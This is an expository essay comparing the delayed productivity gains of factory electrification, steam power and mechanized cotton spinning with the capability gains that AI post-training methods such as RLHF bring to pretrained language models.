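# Delayed gains from complementary inventions: past technologies compared with AI post-training

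## Core technologies, complements and AI post-training

A delayed gain from a complementary invention occurs when an existing technology becomes more useful only after people add something to it, such as a second invention, a better design or a new way of working. The best-known example among economic historians is electric power, which entered American factories in the 1880s but raised their productivity most after the First World War. A similar pattern seems to have appeared in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers make a model far more useful by training it further, at modest cost, after its main training. Researchers have not settled whether the two patterns have the same causes, or whether the older one is any guide to the newer.

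By 1895 the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which had run on water and steam, drew electricity from a new hydroelectric plant upriver. Its motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced and drove the mill's shafts through belts, so that one motor ran 1,200 looms and another 500. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) treats this as typical of the time. Factories changed their source of power but kept the shafts and belts that carried it to the machines. This change offered little gain because fuel usually made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of a product's cost. A factory that cut its fuel bill by a quarter would have lowered its total costs by less than 1 percent. Larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Many reported 20 or 30 percent more output from the same machinery, space and workforce, though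 these were their own estimates.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, could continue almost any piece of text but often failed to do what a user asked. OpenAI then trained it further on examples and rankings from about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that the contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. This training mainly made the model more useful to people. The contractors judged how well it served OpenAI's own customers, which is narrower than general ability. Scores on several standard tests of reading and translation fell at first, and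 the researchers had to adjust their method to recover most of the loss.

The core technology is the invention whose later usefulness is in question, here the electric motor or the pretrained model. The new floor plan and the further training are complementary innovations, or complements, without which the core technology yields little of its possible value. The lag is the time between the arrival of the core technology and the arrival of most of its usable value. It was decades for factory electricity and about two years for GPT-3. Edison's central generating stations date from 1881, and the economic historian Paul David (1990) estimated that electric motors reached half of factories' mechanical drive only around 1920. Share of horsepower is a rough proxy for value, and if anything it overstates the speed of the change, since a motor could turn the old shafts for years before anyone rearranged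 the machines.

A harvest jump is a fast rise in usable value that comes from adding a complement to a core technology while leaving the core largely unchanged. The qualifier "largely" is important for AI.

### Pretraining, post-training and elicitation

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple processing units. Connections of varying strength link the units, and these strengths are called the model's weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a training algorithm runs data through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, and over many repetitions the network picks up patterns that no programmer specified.

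Pretraining is the first and usually the largest round of this. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains openly available models, gives a typical range of 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens in the lecture slides for the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. He calls the result a "glorified autocomplete model". In his example, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 receives the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The model has the knowledge, but it has not learned to answer a question and then stop.

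Post-training is any training that developers apply after pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used three steps that became a template. First, contractors wrote example answers to users' requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and an algorithm strengthens whatever earns a high score from, in this case, the reward model. More recently, developers have often skipped the human ranking where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. They have used such methods to produce "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The October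 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) links these methods to major advances in mathematics, coding and scientific work.

Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has. One way is further training. Others leave the model's weights unchanged, such as wording the request better, giving the model a calculator or search engine, or adding software that splits a task into stages. GPT-3, for example, could answer questions about computer code if the user worded the prompt carefully enough, and the retrained version did so on a plain request. The field uses the term "post-training" loosely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of research on such techniques, groups prompting, tools and surrounding software with further training as "post-training enhancements", although post-training in the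 strict sense includes only methods that change the weights.

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert compares model development to Formula 1, with the pretrained model as the chassis and post-training as the work done during the season. Most teams, he writes, start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season on aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams improve the car more within a season than from one chassis to the next. He reports that his own team raised the average test score of one model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining. He also cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, as saying that most of the improvement in versions 3.6 and 3.7 of its Claude model came from post-training.

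People in the field dispute the comparison's claim that post-training mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. If post-training did only that, a small amount of data should be enough. Yet one project kept improving a model's mathematics with up to 14.3 million worked examples, which looks more like teaching. Lambert answers that most of that gain came from the early part of the data, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems has since produced much better results. He accepts that developers can teach new skills after pretraining, but says it is hard to know whether any given skill is entirely new, since the model may have seen it among the trillions of tokens in its pretraining data.

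Rearranging a factory's machines didn't change the motor, but post-training changes the weights that pretraining set. The core technology therefore stays "largely as it was" only to the extent that post-training elicits abilities the model already has. To the extent that it teaches new ones, part of the jump that looks like a harvest of earlier investment is further investment in the core technology. Lambert's boundary between pretraining and post-training is also blurry. He counts everything after most of pretraining as post-training, including a late phase of training on high-quality web text that others could reasonably assign to pretraining.

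### Technical and organizational complements

Engineers build technical complements into the machine or model, while organizational complements are changes in how users arrange their work. Post-training is a technical complement. Redesigning a firm around a new tool is an organizational one, as was redesigning the factory floor. In the 1982 memorandum *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine attributed the gain in output per unit of labour and capital to electric drive working "through innovation in factory organization". Electrification also had technical complements, most obviously the small motor bolted to a single machine, without which the new layouts would have been impossible.

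A developer can give every customer a newly post-trained model at once, and the customers need do nothing. Organizational complements take more work to spread, because managers in each firm have to work them out again around existing buildings, staff and habits. Technical complements in AI also arrive quickly. In the August 2026 Interconnects post *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, Lambert estimated that research takes three to nine months to go from a paper to use in a leading model, compared with years at large technology companies in the past. This is a practitioner's estimate from a post advertising his book, but the GPT-3 episode is consistent with lags this short.

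Comparing factory electrification with post-training means comparing a mostly organizational change with a technical one. A closer match for electrification may be the later, slower process in which firms that already have a capable assistant decide which tasks to give it and who checks the results.

### Level jumps and rate changes

Gains can also differ in shape, as either a level jump, which is a single step far above the trend followed by growth at the old pace, or a rate change, which is a lasting change in the trend's slope. Suppose a technology's usable value is 100 and grows by 2 percent a year. A complement that raises this value by 30 percent at once after year 5 produces a level jump. If growth instead rises to 4 percent after year 5 and stays there, that is a rate change.

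| Year | Old trend | Level jump of 30% | Rate change to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 6 | 113 | 146 | 115 |
| 10 | 122 | 158 | 134 |
| 20 | 149 | 193 | 199 |
| 30 | 181 | 235 | 294 |

In year 6 the level jump is obvious and the rate change is barely visible. By year 19 the rate change has overtaken the jump, and the gap keeps widening. A method that looks for sudden breaks will detect the jump but miss the rate change. The 30 percent jump equals about 13 years of progress at the old rate, which would exceed the ten-year threshold for a "discontinuity" used by AI Impacts, a research group that has catalogued such breaks. The rate change adds only about one extra year of progress each year, so no single year comes near the threshold.

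Level jumps can also look like a rate change when they are spread over time. If an industry has a hundred equal factories, and five of them reorganize each year and each get a level jump of 30 percent when they do, the industry's growth rate rises by about 1.5 percentage points at first, stays higher for twenty years and then falls back. In year ten, the industry's figures would look like a rate change, although every factory had either had a level jump or not yet reorganized.

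American manufacturing roughly fits this pattern. In the figures Devine uses, output per hour of labour grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 percent after, with the fastest growth in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, call this acceleration a "discontinuity", meaning a break in the growth rate rather than a leap of ten or more years' progress. (A general purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions; electricity is the usual example.) Post-training reaches all of a model's users at once, so it is more likely to show up as a jump in the aggregate level, at least on measures of what the model can do. Firms may well put it to use at different times, as factories did with electricity.

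### Why the shape of the gains matters for forecasts

Forecasts of smooth AI progress rely on datasets that count how often past technologies leapt ahead of their trends, and on the fairly steady exponential growth in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the largest known training runs up to August 2026 and finds that the exponential growth is continuing, but cautions that recent values are estimates and may change.

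AI models could improve with little new pretraining compute, and a chart of training runs would not show when such a gain was coming. Some of the techniques that Epoch AI surveyed match the effect of 5 to 20 times more training compute for under one percent of the cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more data. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the newer model with less computation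 than the older one, so a forecaster who ranked models by training compute would have placed GPT-5 below its predecessor.

None of this proves that progress came in jumps. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, counting the experiments behind it, and OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Post-training has itself become expensive, and companies scale it up every year. If its results arrive as many small improvements, a forecaster who counts all of the compute may again find a smooth curve.

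Delayed gains matter most in practice to people who must judge a model on the day of its release. If cheap complements can make the model more useful later, a test that day measures only part of what it will do in use. Epoch AI therefore proposes that developers include a "safety buffer" in their safety policies. Restrictions would take effect before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, to leave room for the improvements that post-training and better elicitation will probably bring.

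## Case history: electric power in American factories, 1880–1930

American factories took about half a century to replace steam and water power with electricity. Devine reconstructed this history from trade journals and engineers' meetings of the time, and distinguished four ways of driving machines, whose use overlapped for decades.

### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power between floors through holes in the ceiling. Other belts ran from these line shafts to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use. By estimates from the period, turning the shafts alone took a third to three-quarters of the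 engine's power. To change a machine's speed, the operator moved its belt to a different pulley, but most shafts had only two or three. Belts also slipped under load, which made speeds uneven and hurt the quality of the work. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but the early ones usually delivered less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague introduced reliable larger motors in 1885, and manufacturers began to replace steam engines with them. As at the Ponemah mill, they kept the shafts and belts, and so also the building, the rows of machines and the method of changing speed. Any saving was in energy and depended on the size of the plant. Small steam engines wasted fuel, so a small workshop usually paid less for electricity. For a large plant, steam was cheaper unless it could draw on cheap power from a distant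 river or coal depot. Using motors to drive the old shafts and belts in this way was no longer common by the end of the First World War, although one shoe factory in Maine did so until 1962.

The next system, group drive, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The engineer H. C. Spaulding argued for it in 1891, and General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, soon had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 separate shops. Group drive saved energy mainly because a department could stop its motor when it had no work, and partly because shorter shafts lost less energy to friction. A typical plant burned 20 to 25 percent less coal.

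Group drive also gave architects and managers more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts and shafts alone. Firms could move the steam plant into the basement or another building. They could also do without the holes in floors and walls through which fire spread, so many paid lower insurance premiums. Machines that did related work could stand together in one shop. Within each shop, though, the machines still lined up along a shaft, and operators still changed speed by moving belts.

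Some owners were already paying for benefits other than energy. In 1893 a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose General Electric's plan for seventeen ceiling-mounted motors, although it was the most expensive bid. The motors kept dirt out of the air, took up no floor space and produced no sparks that could ignite the lint in the room.

Unit drive, the last of the four systems, put a motor on each machine. It removed the friction of the shafts and sometimes almost doubled the efficiency of the power system at full load. Because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand rather than the average demand of a group, the motors together often had five to seven times the capacity of the shared motor they replaced. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive.

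Unit drive changed the building and the floor plan more than group drive had. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter and put in skylights. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, which reduced the carrying of materials. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. The Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building.

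Control of speed improved too. With a direct-current motor, an operator could vary the speed over a range of three or four to one by turning a dial, without leaving the work to shift a belt. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler, but they ran well at only one speed. They became more attractive after 1900, as manufacturers bought more machines that did a single job within a narrow range of speeds. Devine could not tell whether the new motors caused this specialization or resulted from it.

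Fuel, equipment and maintenance for driving the machinery together made up less than a tenth of production costs, and probably closer to a twentieth. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

### Diffusion and productivity

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the capacity to drive factory machinery in 1899, about 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. These figures, which Devine took from industrial censuses and related sources, fit Paul David's date of around 1920 for the halfway point. David (1989) suggested that people in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos (generators) "everywhere but in the economic statistics". That absence is easy to explain for 1900, when so few factories used motors to drive machines, but harder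 to explain for the next twenty years.

The table shows the spread of motors alongside manufacturing productivity. The figures for total factor productivity (output relative to all measured inputs combined) come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). The last two columns are annual averages calculated from the indexes Devine reproduces.

| Period | Motors' share of drive capacity at end of period | Total factor productivity, growth per year | Output per hour of labour, growth per year | Output per unit of capital, growth per year |
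|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1909 | 25% | 0.7% | 1.4% | −1.3% |
| 1909–1919 | 53% | 0.2% | 1.1% | −1.9% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| 1929–1937 | n/a | just under 2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

Electric motors' share of factory horsepower more than doubled between 1909 and 1919, yet productivity barely grew. In the following decade, the share rose by slightly less and productivity grew rapidly. If motors alone had produced the gain, productivity growth should have been more similar in the two decades. However, World War I disrupted the first decade, and uncounted investment in reorganization may have made its productivity growth look lower than it was. The horsepower figures also include motors that still turned old line shafts.

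No one collected statistics on which drive system factories used, so Devine dates the spread of unit drive from indirect evidence, including engineers' debates and the slow redesign of machine tools. His figures for total power capacity are another clue. Capacity grew slightly more slowly than capital from 1909 to 1919, then rose by 47 percent from 1919 to 1929, while capital input rose by only 8 percent. Unit drive needed several times as much motor capacity, so a widespread switch to it in the 1920s would have had this effect.

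The surge was also broad. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s, and the exception, transportation equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the decade before. David and Wright therefore judged the growth to be what the economist Arnold Harberger called yeast-like, rising everywhere, rather than mushroom-like, coming up in scattered places. Output per unit of capital rose in 15 of 17 groups in the 1920s, after falling in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. It tended to rise more in the industries that had electrified more.

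Recovery from the war also doesn't seem to explain the change. Trend growth in output per hour rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914, before most of the wartime disruption, to 5.1 percent in 1919–1929. The gain was concentrated in manufacturing, where growth of 5.3 percent a year compounded to nearly 70 percent over the decade. Total factor productivity grew by about 22 percent in the whole private economy over the same decade, and by 14 percent on farms.

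### Why the gains came late

David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner who had already paid for an engine, shafts and a multi-storey building compared the running costs of that plant with the full cost of a new one, so it often made sense to wait. Adding motors to the old plant was cheaper than building a new one, but the old building and shafts limited what the motors could do. New factories did not have this problem, so electric utilities found it easier to sell power to firms building new factories than to firms that already generated their own.

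Evidence from cotton mills supports this account. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used annual state reports to follow 714 North Carolina mills between 1905 and 1926. Steam-powered mills were more likely to electrify than water-powered mills, and he attributes the difference to money already sunk in water power. But water wheels also need no fuel, so their owners had less to save by switching, which may explain part of the difference.

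Cheap electricity from central power stations also arrived late. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36 percent in 1909 to 57 percent in 1919. After 1895, alternating current made it economical to send power over long distances. Steam turbines, which became the main type of generating engine around 1917, made large stations much cheaper to run. David and Wright point out that regulation of utilities also largely shifted from town governments to the states, which helped utilities raise money and build regional networks. The real price of their electricity fell substantially from 1914–1917 onwards.

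Many large firms got round the shortage by building their own generators, but small firms often could not afford to. Some small firms had rented space in a large building where the landlord supplied power from a turning shaft, and they first got electricity from utilities. The shortage also made location matter. Damron found that factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres.

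Even a firm with money and cheap power needed someone who knew how to design an electric factory, and few people knew how. Toolmakers still built machines to run from a belt. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to take individual motors, and an engineer named F. B. Duncan complained that the tools needed a complete redesign. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Engineers also disagreed about which system was best. As late as 1926 a General Electric specialist found it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in a plant.

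Some companies helped spread the knowledge. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and designed the installations for free, because a badly planned conversion might produce no gain. Henry Ford was open about the methods of his Highland Park car plant, which combined group and unit drive with a moving assembly line. Other firms copied these methods widely in the 1920s.

The labour market helps to explain why so many firms changed in the same decade. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this flow, and new laws in the early 1920s kept it from resuming. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years before. Layouts that saved labour were now worth more, and the potential savings were large. Damron cites a 1934 estimate that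 moving materials accounted for more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. Employers also hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which suited plants where one careless worker could hold up the entire line.

High investment in the 1920s then let firms build new plants instead of patching up old ones. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to largely independent developments in electric power and the labour market that coincided. On this view, the technology made the gain possible, but immigration law and the business cycle strongly affected its timing and size.

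### Britain, Japan and other industrial countries

We can check this account against other countries, which used the same motors under different conditions. David and Wright found a smaller version of the American pattern in Britain. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.6 percent a year before 1914 and by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, and output per unit of capital rose in every manufacturing group. Both the gains and cheap power came later than in the United States. Parliament set up a national electricity board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933.

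Between 1913 and 1924, manufacturing wages, measured against wholesale prices, rose by about 4.5 percent a year in both countries, so wages cannot explain why the British surge was so much weaker. David and Wright point instead to American managers, who had long experience of expensive labour, and to American high schools. Employers in the new plants wanted people who could read instructions, learn a series of routines and turn up reliably, and a high school diploma was a sign of this. Britain's apprenticeships were declining, and no comparable system had replaced them. Britain also lost export markets in the 1920s and had an overvalued currency, so schooling and management are plausible causes of the gap but hardly the only ones.

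Manufacturing productivity grew more smoothly in Japan than in the United States, rising by 2.2 percent a year in 1908–1920, 4.3 percent in 1920–1930 and 2.2 percent in 1930–1938. Small motors allowed many Japanese weaving workshops to mechanize for the first time, so electrification and mechanization happened together. David and Wright suggest that the First World War held back investment in American factories, which then caught up quickly in the 1920s. If so, part of the American jump was growth postponed from the previous decade. The Japanese evidence supports this only weakly, because an older set of estimates shows productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years just before and after.

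Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, compared the United States with Britain, Germany and Japan, separating the trend in output per worker from the business cycle. They dated the American acceleration to 1906–1924, well before the boom of the late 1920s. The other three countries were ten to fifteen years behind in their use of electricity. Productivity accelerated later in Britain and Japan, but in Germany it did not accelerate relative to its earlier trend. Ristuccia and Solomou concluded that electricity was possibly necessary for faster growth in this period but certainly not sufficient.

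Ristuccia and Solomou were more sceptical in their later paper, *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, which added France, where productivity growth rose in the 1920s and stalled in the 1930s. The four countries outside the United States had followed similar paths in their use of electricity, yet their productivity went in different directions. The paper also disputed David and Wright's claim that British factories had caught up with American ones in electrification by the end of the 1930s. For most of the interwar period, an American factory worker had about three times as much electricity to work with as a European one. Both claims could be true, since electricity can supply a similar share of factory power in two countries even if workers in one use much less of it.

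The same paper tests the link within Britain, across 108 manufacturing industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was 0.22, so one accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. With a rough substitute for total factor productivity, the correlation rose to 0.39. However, the British census did not record capital, so Ristuccia and Solomou had to assume that investment grew in step with electricity use.

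This result counts against the view that electricity raised productivity wherever factories adopted it. It counts less against the view that the gain depended on reorganization, because a firm could have bought more electricity without changing its layout, or changed its layout without buying much more. Five years that included the worst of the Depression are also a short time in which to look for the effects of new factory designs. But if electricity use is a poor guide to reorganization, the national figures for the United States, which rest on a similar measure, are also weaker evidence that the gain depended on reorganization.

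### How much was due to electricity, and how long was the lag?

Electrification probably explains only part of the surge. Damron notes that economic historians have credited it with between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929. That would be about 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points of the 5.3 percent a year, which is still more than total productivity growth in either of the earlier periods in the table. David and Wright treat Ford's assembly line, mechanical handling of materials and continuous production in the chemical industry as branches of the electrical revolution, because electricity made each of them easier or more useful. A historian who counted them as separate inventions would give electricity less credit.

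The core technology also improved throughout the period, which makes it harder to attribute factories' gains to an old invention. Nikola Tesla invented the alternating-current motor in 1888, and Westinghouse began to sell it in 1892. It was cheaper than the direct-current motor and needed less attention, and utilities increasingly supplied the current to run it. By 1925, factory owners could buy better motors than in 1885 and paid less for power.

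These improvements probably affected the spread of unit drive more than the gain in each factory. The reports of 20 or 30 percent more output date from 1901, when most industrial motors still ran on direct current and few machine tools had been designed for use with motors. If those reports are even roughly right, a large part of the gain was available with the early motors. Later improvements made that gain affordable for many more firms and easier to obtain without expert help.

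The length of the lag depends on the dates chosen. Motors supplied half of factory drive capacity by 1919, which was 36 years after the first probable use of a motor in a factory, 27 years after the first sale of alternating-current motors, and two to five years after the fall in utility prices in 1914–1917. The end date is just as uncertain. The acceleration that Ristuccia and Solomou identify begins in 1906, 23 years after the first motor, while the fastest growth in the table begins in 1919.

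The longest of these figures measures how long the motor took to become widely useful, while the shortest measures how quickly manufacturers responded once cheap power was available. The shortest figure suggests that manufacturers spent much of the delay waiting for other things to exist. It makes their response look somewhat faster than it was, because a quarter of drive capacity was already electric by 1909, and many factories that had motors by 1919 had yet to adopt unit drive.

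### Evidence from individual mills and counties

National totals cannot separate these explanations, because motors, wages, investment and factory design all changed at once. Recent studies instead compare factories or places that electrified at different times. Damron studied cotton mills, a good case because the share using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926, while the share using steam fell from 82 to 17 percent. He compared each mill with itself before and after electrification, which removes the effect of any permanent advantage early adopters had. He also used 15,738 observations of factories in other industries, most of which he could not follow from year to year.

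Electrified factories raised their output and productivity relative to the others. They used more capital and energy, but these explained relatively little of the increase in output per worker. The mills did not switch to better products or run more night shifts, so neither explains the increase. Better organization of the work may explain the rest, which would fit Devine's account, but the state's reports recorded which kinds of power a mill used and not how it arranged its machines. The method also cannot rule out that some mills hired a better manager in the same year they electrified. Average wages rose in electrified factories, with the largest gains going to the best-paid workers, and labour's share of output fell.

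In the working paper *Powering Up Productivity* (2020, revised 2024), Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues challenge the idea of a long lag more directly. They assembled census figures for 156 industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Their method relies on differences between industries and between counties. Industries that had used much more power than others before electricity arrived had more to gain from it, and some counties were within 70 kilometres of an early hydroelectric plant when sending power further was expensive or impossible.

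In counties near hydropower, the researchers measured the productivity gap between energy-intensive industries and other industries, then compared it with the same gap in counties further away. This removes the effect of a riverside city's general advantages, since those help all its industries. It also removes the effect of nationwide growth in any one industry, since that occurs in both groups of counties.

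Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that electricity's effects were slow to arrive nationally but fast wherever factories could get cheap power. By 1900, output per worker in energy-intensive industries was growing faster near hydropower than elsewhere. By 1920, productivity in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use, relative to one at the 25th, had grown about 10 percent faster near hydroelectric plants than elsewhere. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, energy-intensive industries were also using more capital and employing people in a wider range of occupations, with a smaller share in medium-skilled jobs. When the researchers compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long lag.

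The authors think that cheap energy may have directly produced much of this effect. That is hard to reconcile with energy's small share of a typical factory's costs, although energy-intensive industries had more to save. Distance from a hydroelectric plant is also only a proxy for access to electricity. In *The Social Consequences of Technological Change*, Benetti (2026) has digitized maps of the high-voltage network from 1900 to 1940. She uses them to study immigrant workers, but they would also allow a closer test of factory productivity.

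If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, much of the national delay came from waiting for power lines, and factory managers adapted faster than the older histories suggest. Their account does not fully explain the decade from 1909 to 1919, when access to electricity spread rapidly and motors went from a quarter to half of factory drive, but total factor productivity hardly moved. Part of the explanation may be that they measure output per worker, which rises when firms buy more equipment even if they don't use it more efficiently. Total factor productivity counts equipment as an input, and across American manufacturing it did not rise quickly until the 1920s, when output began to grow much faster than capital.

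## Comparative history: steam, cotton spinning, computers and adoption across countries

Studies of other major technologies suggest that long delays like factory electricity's are common, but that the need to reorganize work explains only some of them. Economic historians have measured when steam power, mechanized cotton spinning and computers raised productivity, and economists have estimated how long dozens of technologies took to reach different countries.

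### Steam power in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, yet steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth for the next sixty years. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated its contribution with growth accounting, which divides growth among the inputs that produced it and attributes the remainder to efficiency. He counted the gain from giving each worker more steam power, which he calculated by multiplying the growth of horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. He also counted the gain from cheaper steam power, which freed resources for other uses. For example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910 at constant prices. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910, this saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84 percent of national output. Spread over forty years, that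 is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

The table shows his estimates of what steam added to the growth of output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | n/a | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | n/a | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

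An earlier version of Crafts (2004) put the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years, and the published version put it at about 100. The two figures roughly match the start and end of the peak period, 1850–1870.

For much of this time, water power was better value. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost the same in 1830 as in 1800, then became about 60 percent cheaper by 1870. High-pressure engines burned far less coal than Watt's low-pressure engines, but they needed boilers that could withstand the pressure. Arthur Woolf pioneered these engines early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was expensive enough to make them worthwhile for tin mines. Textile mills could use them profitably only after the Lancashire boiler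 was invented in the early 1840s.

Steam's gains took even longer to arrive than electricity's, but for a different reason. A manufacturer who owned one of Watt's engines in 1790 couldn't have got the later gains by rearranging his mill, because they required a better engine. Watt's design had used about 60 percent less coal per horsepower than its predecessor, and high-pressure engines cut consumption by roughly another 60 percent by the middle of the nineteenth century. These gains came from changes in the core technology, so they were not a harvest jump.

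Railways, which supplied about two-thirds of steam's contribution in 1850–1870, also required new investment so large that by 1855 their capital was worth 30 percent of a year's national output. Their contribution was already substantial by 1850, only 20 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. The lag of 80 to 100 years therefore measures how long engineers took to make steam much more useful, and is weak evidence of how slowly factory owners reacted to it.

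Crafts did not count the gains from concentrating production in larger plants and towns, which would make steam more like the electrical case. Other historians have argued that the Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, helped manufacturers to do this. It ran more evenly than earlier engines and used less fuel. Crafts thought the gains from concentration were probably more important after 1850 than before, so including them would make steam's contribution larger and even more concentrated in the later period.

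### Mechanized cotton spinning in France

British inventors developed the spinning jenny, the water frame and the mule in the 1760s and 1770s. These machines spun many threads at once, while a woman at a spinning wheel could spin only one. Some of the gain came early. By one estimate, the first jenny alone tripled output per worker, and the real price of the finest yarn fell by 93 percent between 1785 and 1800. But the machines also moved spinning from workers' homes into mills, which owners had to learn how to build and run.

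Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied how French mill owners reorganized production. They compared a government survey of 340 cotton spinning mills in 1806 with a census of 528 from around 1840. They made the same comparison for paper mills and metalworks, which had operated as centralized plants for centuries. All three industries adopted new British methods during the period, but only cotton spinners had to invent a new way of organizing production.

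Output per worker in the spinning mills more than doubled between 1806 and 1840, a rise of 82 percent when measured as a difference in logarithms. The average increase alone is weak evidence for the value of reorganization, because metalworks improved almost as quickly without it, by 2.35 percent a year compared with 2.42 percent in spinning.

The stronger evidence is that productivity in cotton spinning grew fastest at the bottom of the distribution. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile, and by 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Productivity rose by 3.9 percent a year at the 10th percentile and by 1.0 percent at the 90th. Unproductive mills closed and better ones opened, while few of the survivors caught up. In paper and metals, productivity rose more evenly across the whole range of plants.

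A good cotton mill was hard to design because it had to meet several requirements at once. Cotton passed through a sequence of machines that ran continuously, so the machines had to be arranged in the order of the work. The building had to be wide enough for one worker to tend two spinning mules placed back to back. Shafts and gears had to carry power to every floor, and the walls had to withstand the vibration. Spinners needed plenty of light, but gas lamps could set fire to the cotton dust. One serious mistake could impair the whole mill, which would explain why so many early mills did badly.

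Mill owners also had to learn how to manage workers who were used to setting their own pace at home. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece. In a mill, the machinery set the pace and people worked in teams, so it was hard to tell how much each person contributed. Some owners paid whole teams or hired families as a unit. British employers did not settle on paying above the going rate to encourage effort until around 1830.

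Juhász and colleagues found several signs that owners were learning more about organization than about the machines. Early mills varied almost at random in how many floors they had and how square they were, but later designs converged. In the early period, newer mills were more productive than older ones, even after the researchers allowed for newer machinery. If operating the machines had been the main difficulty, the older mills should have been more productive. Mills near a productive competitor did better in 1806 but not in 1840, presumably because knowledge of good design had spread by then.

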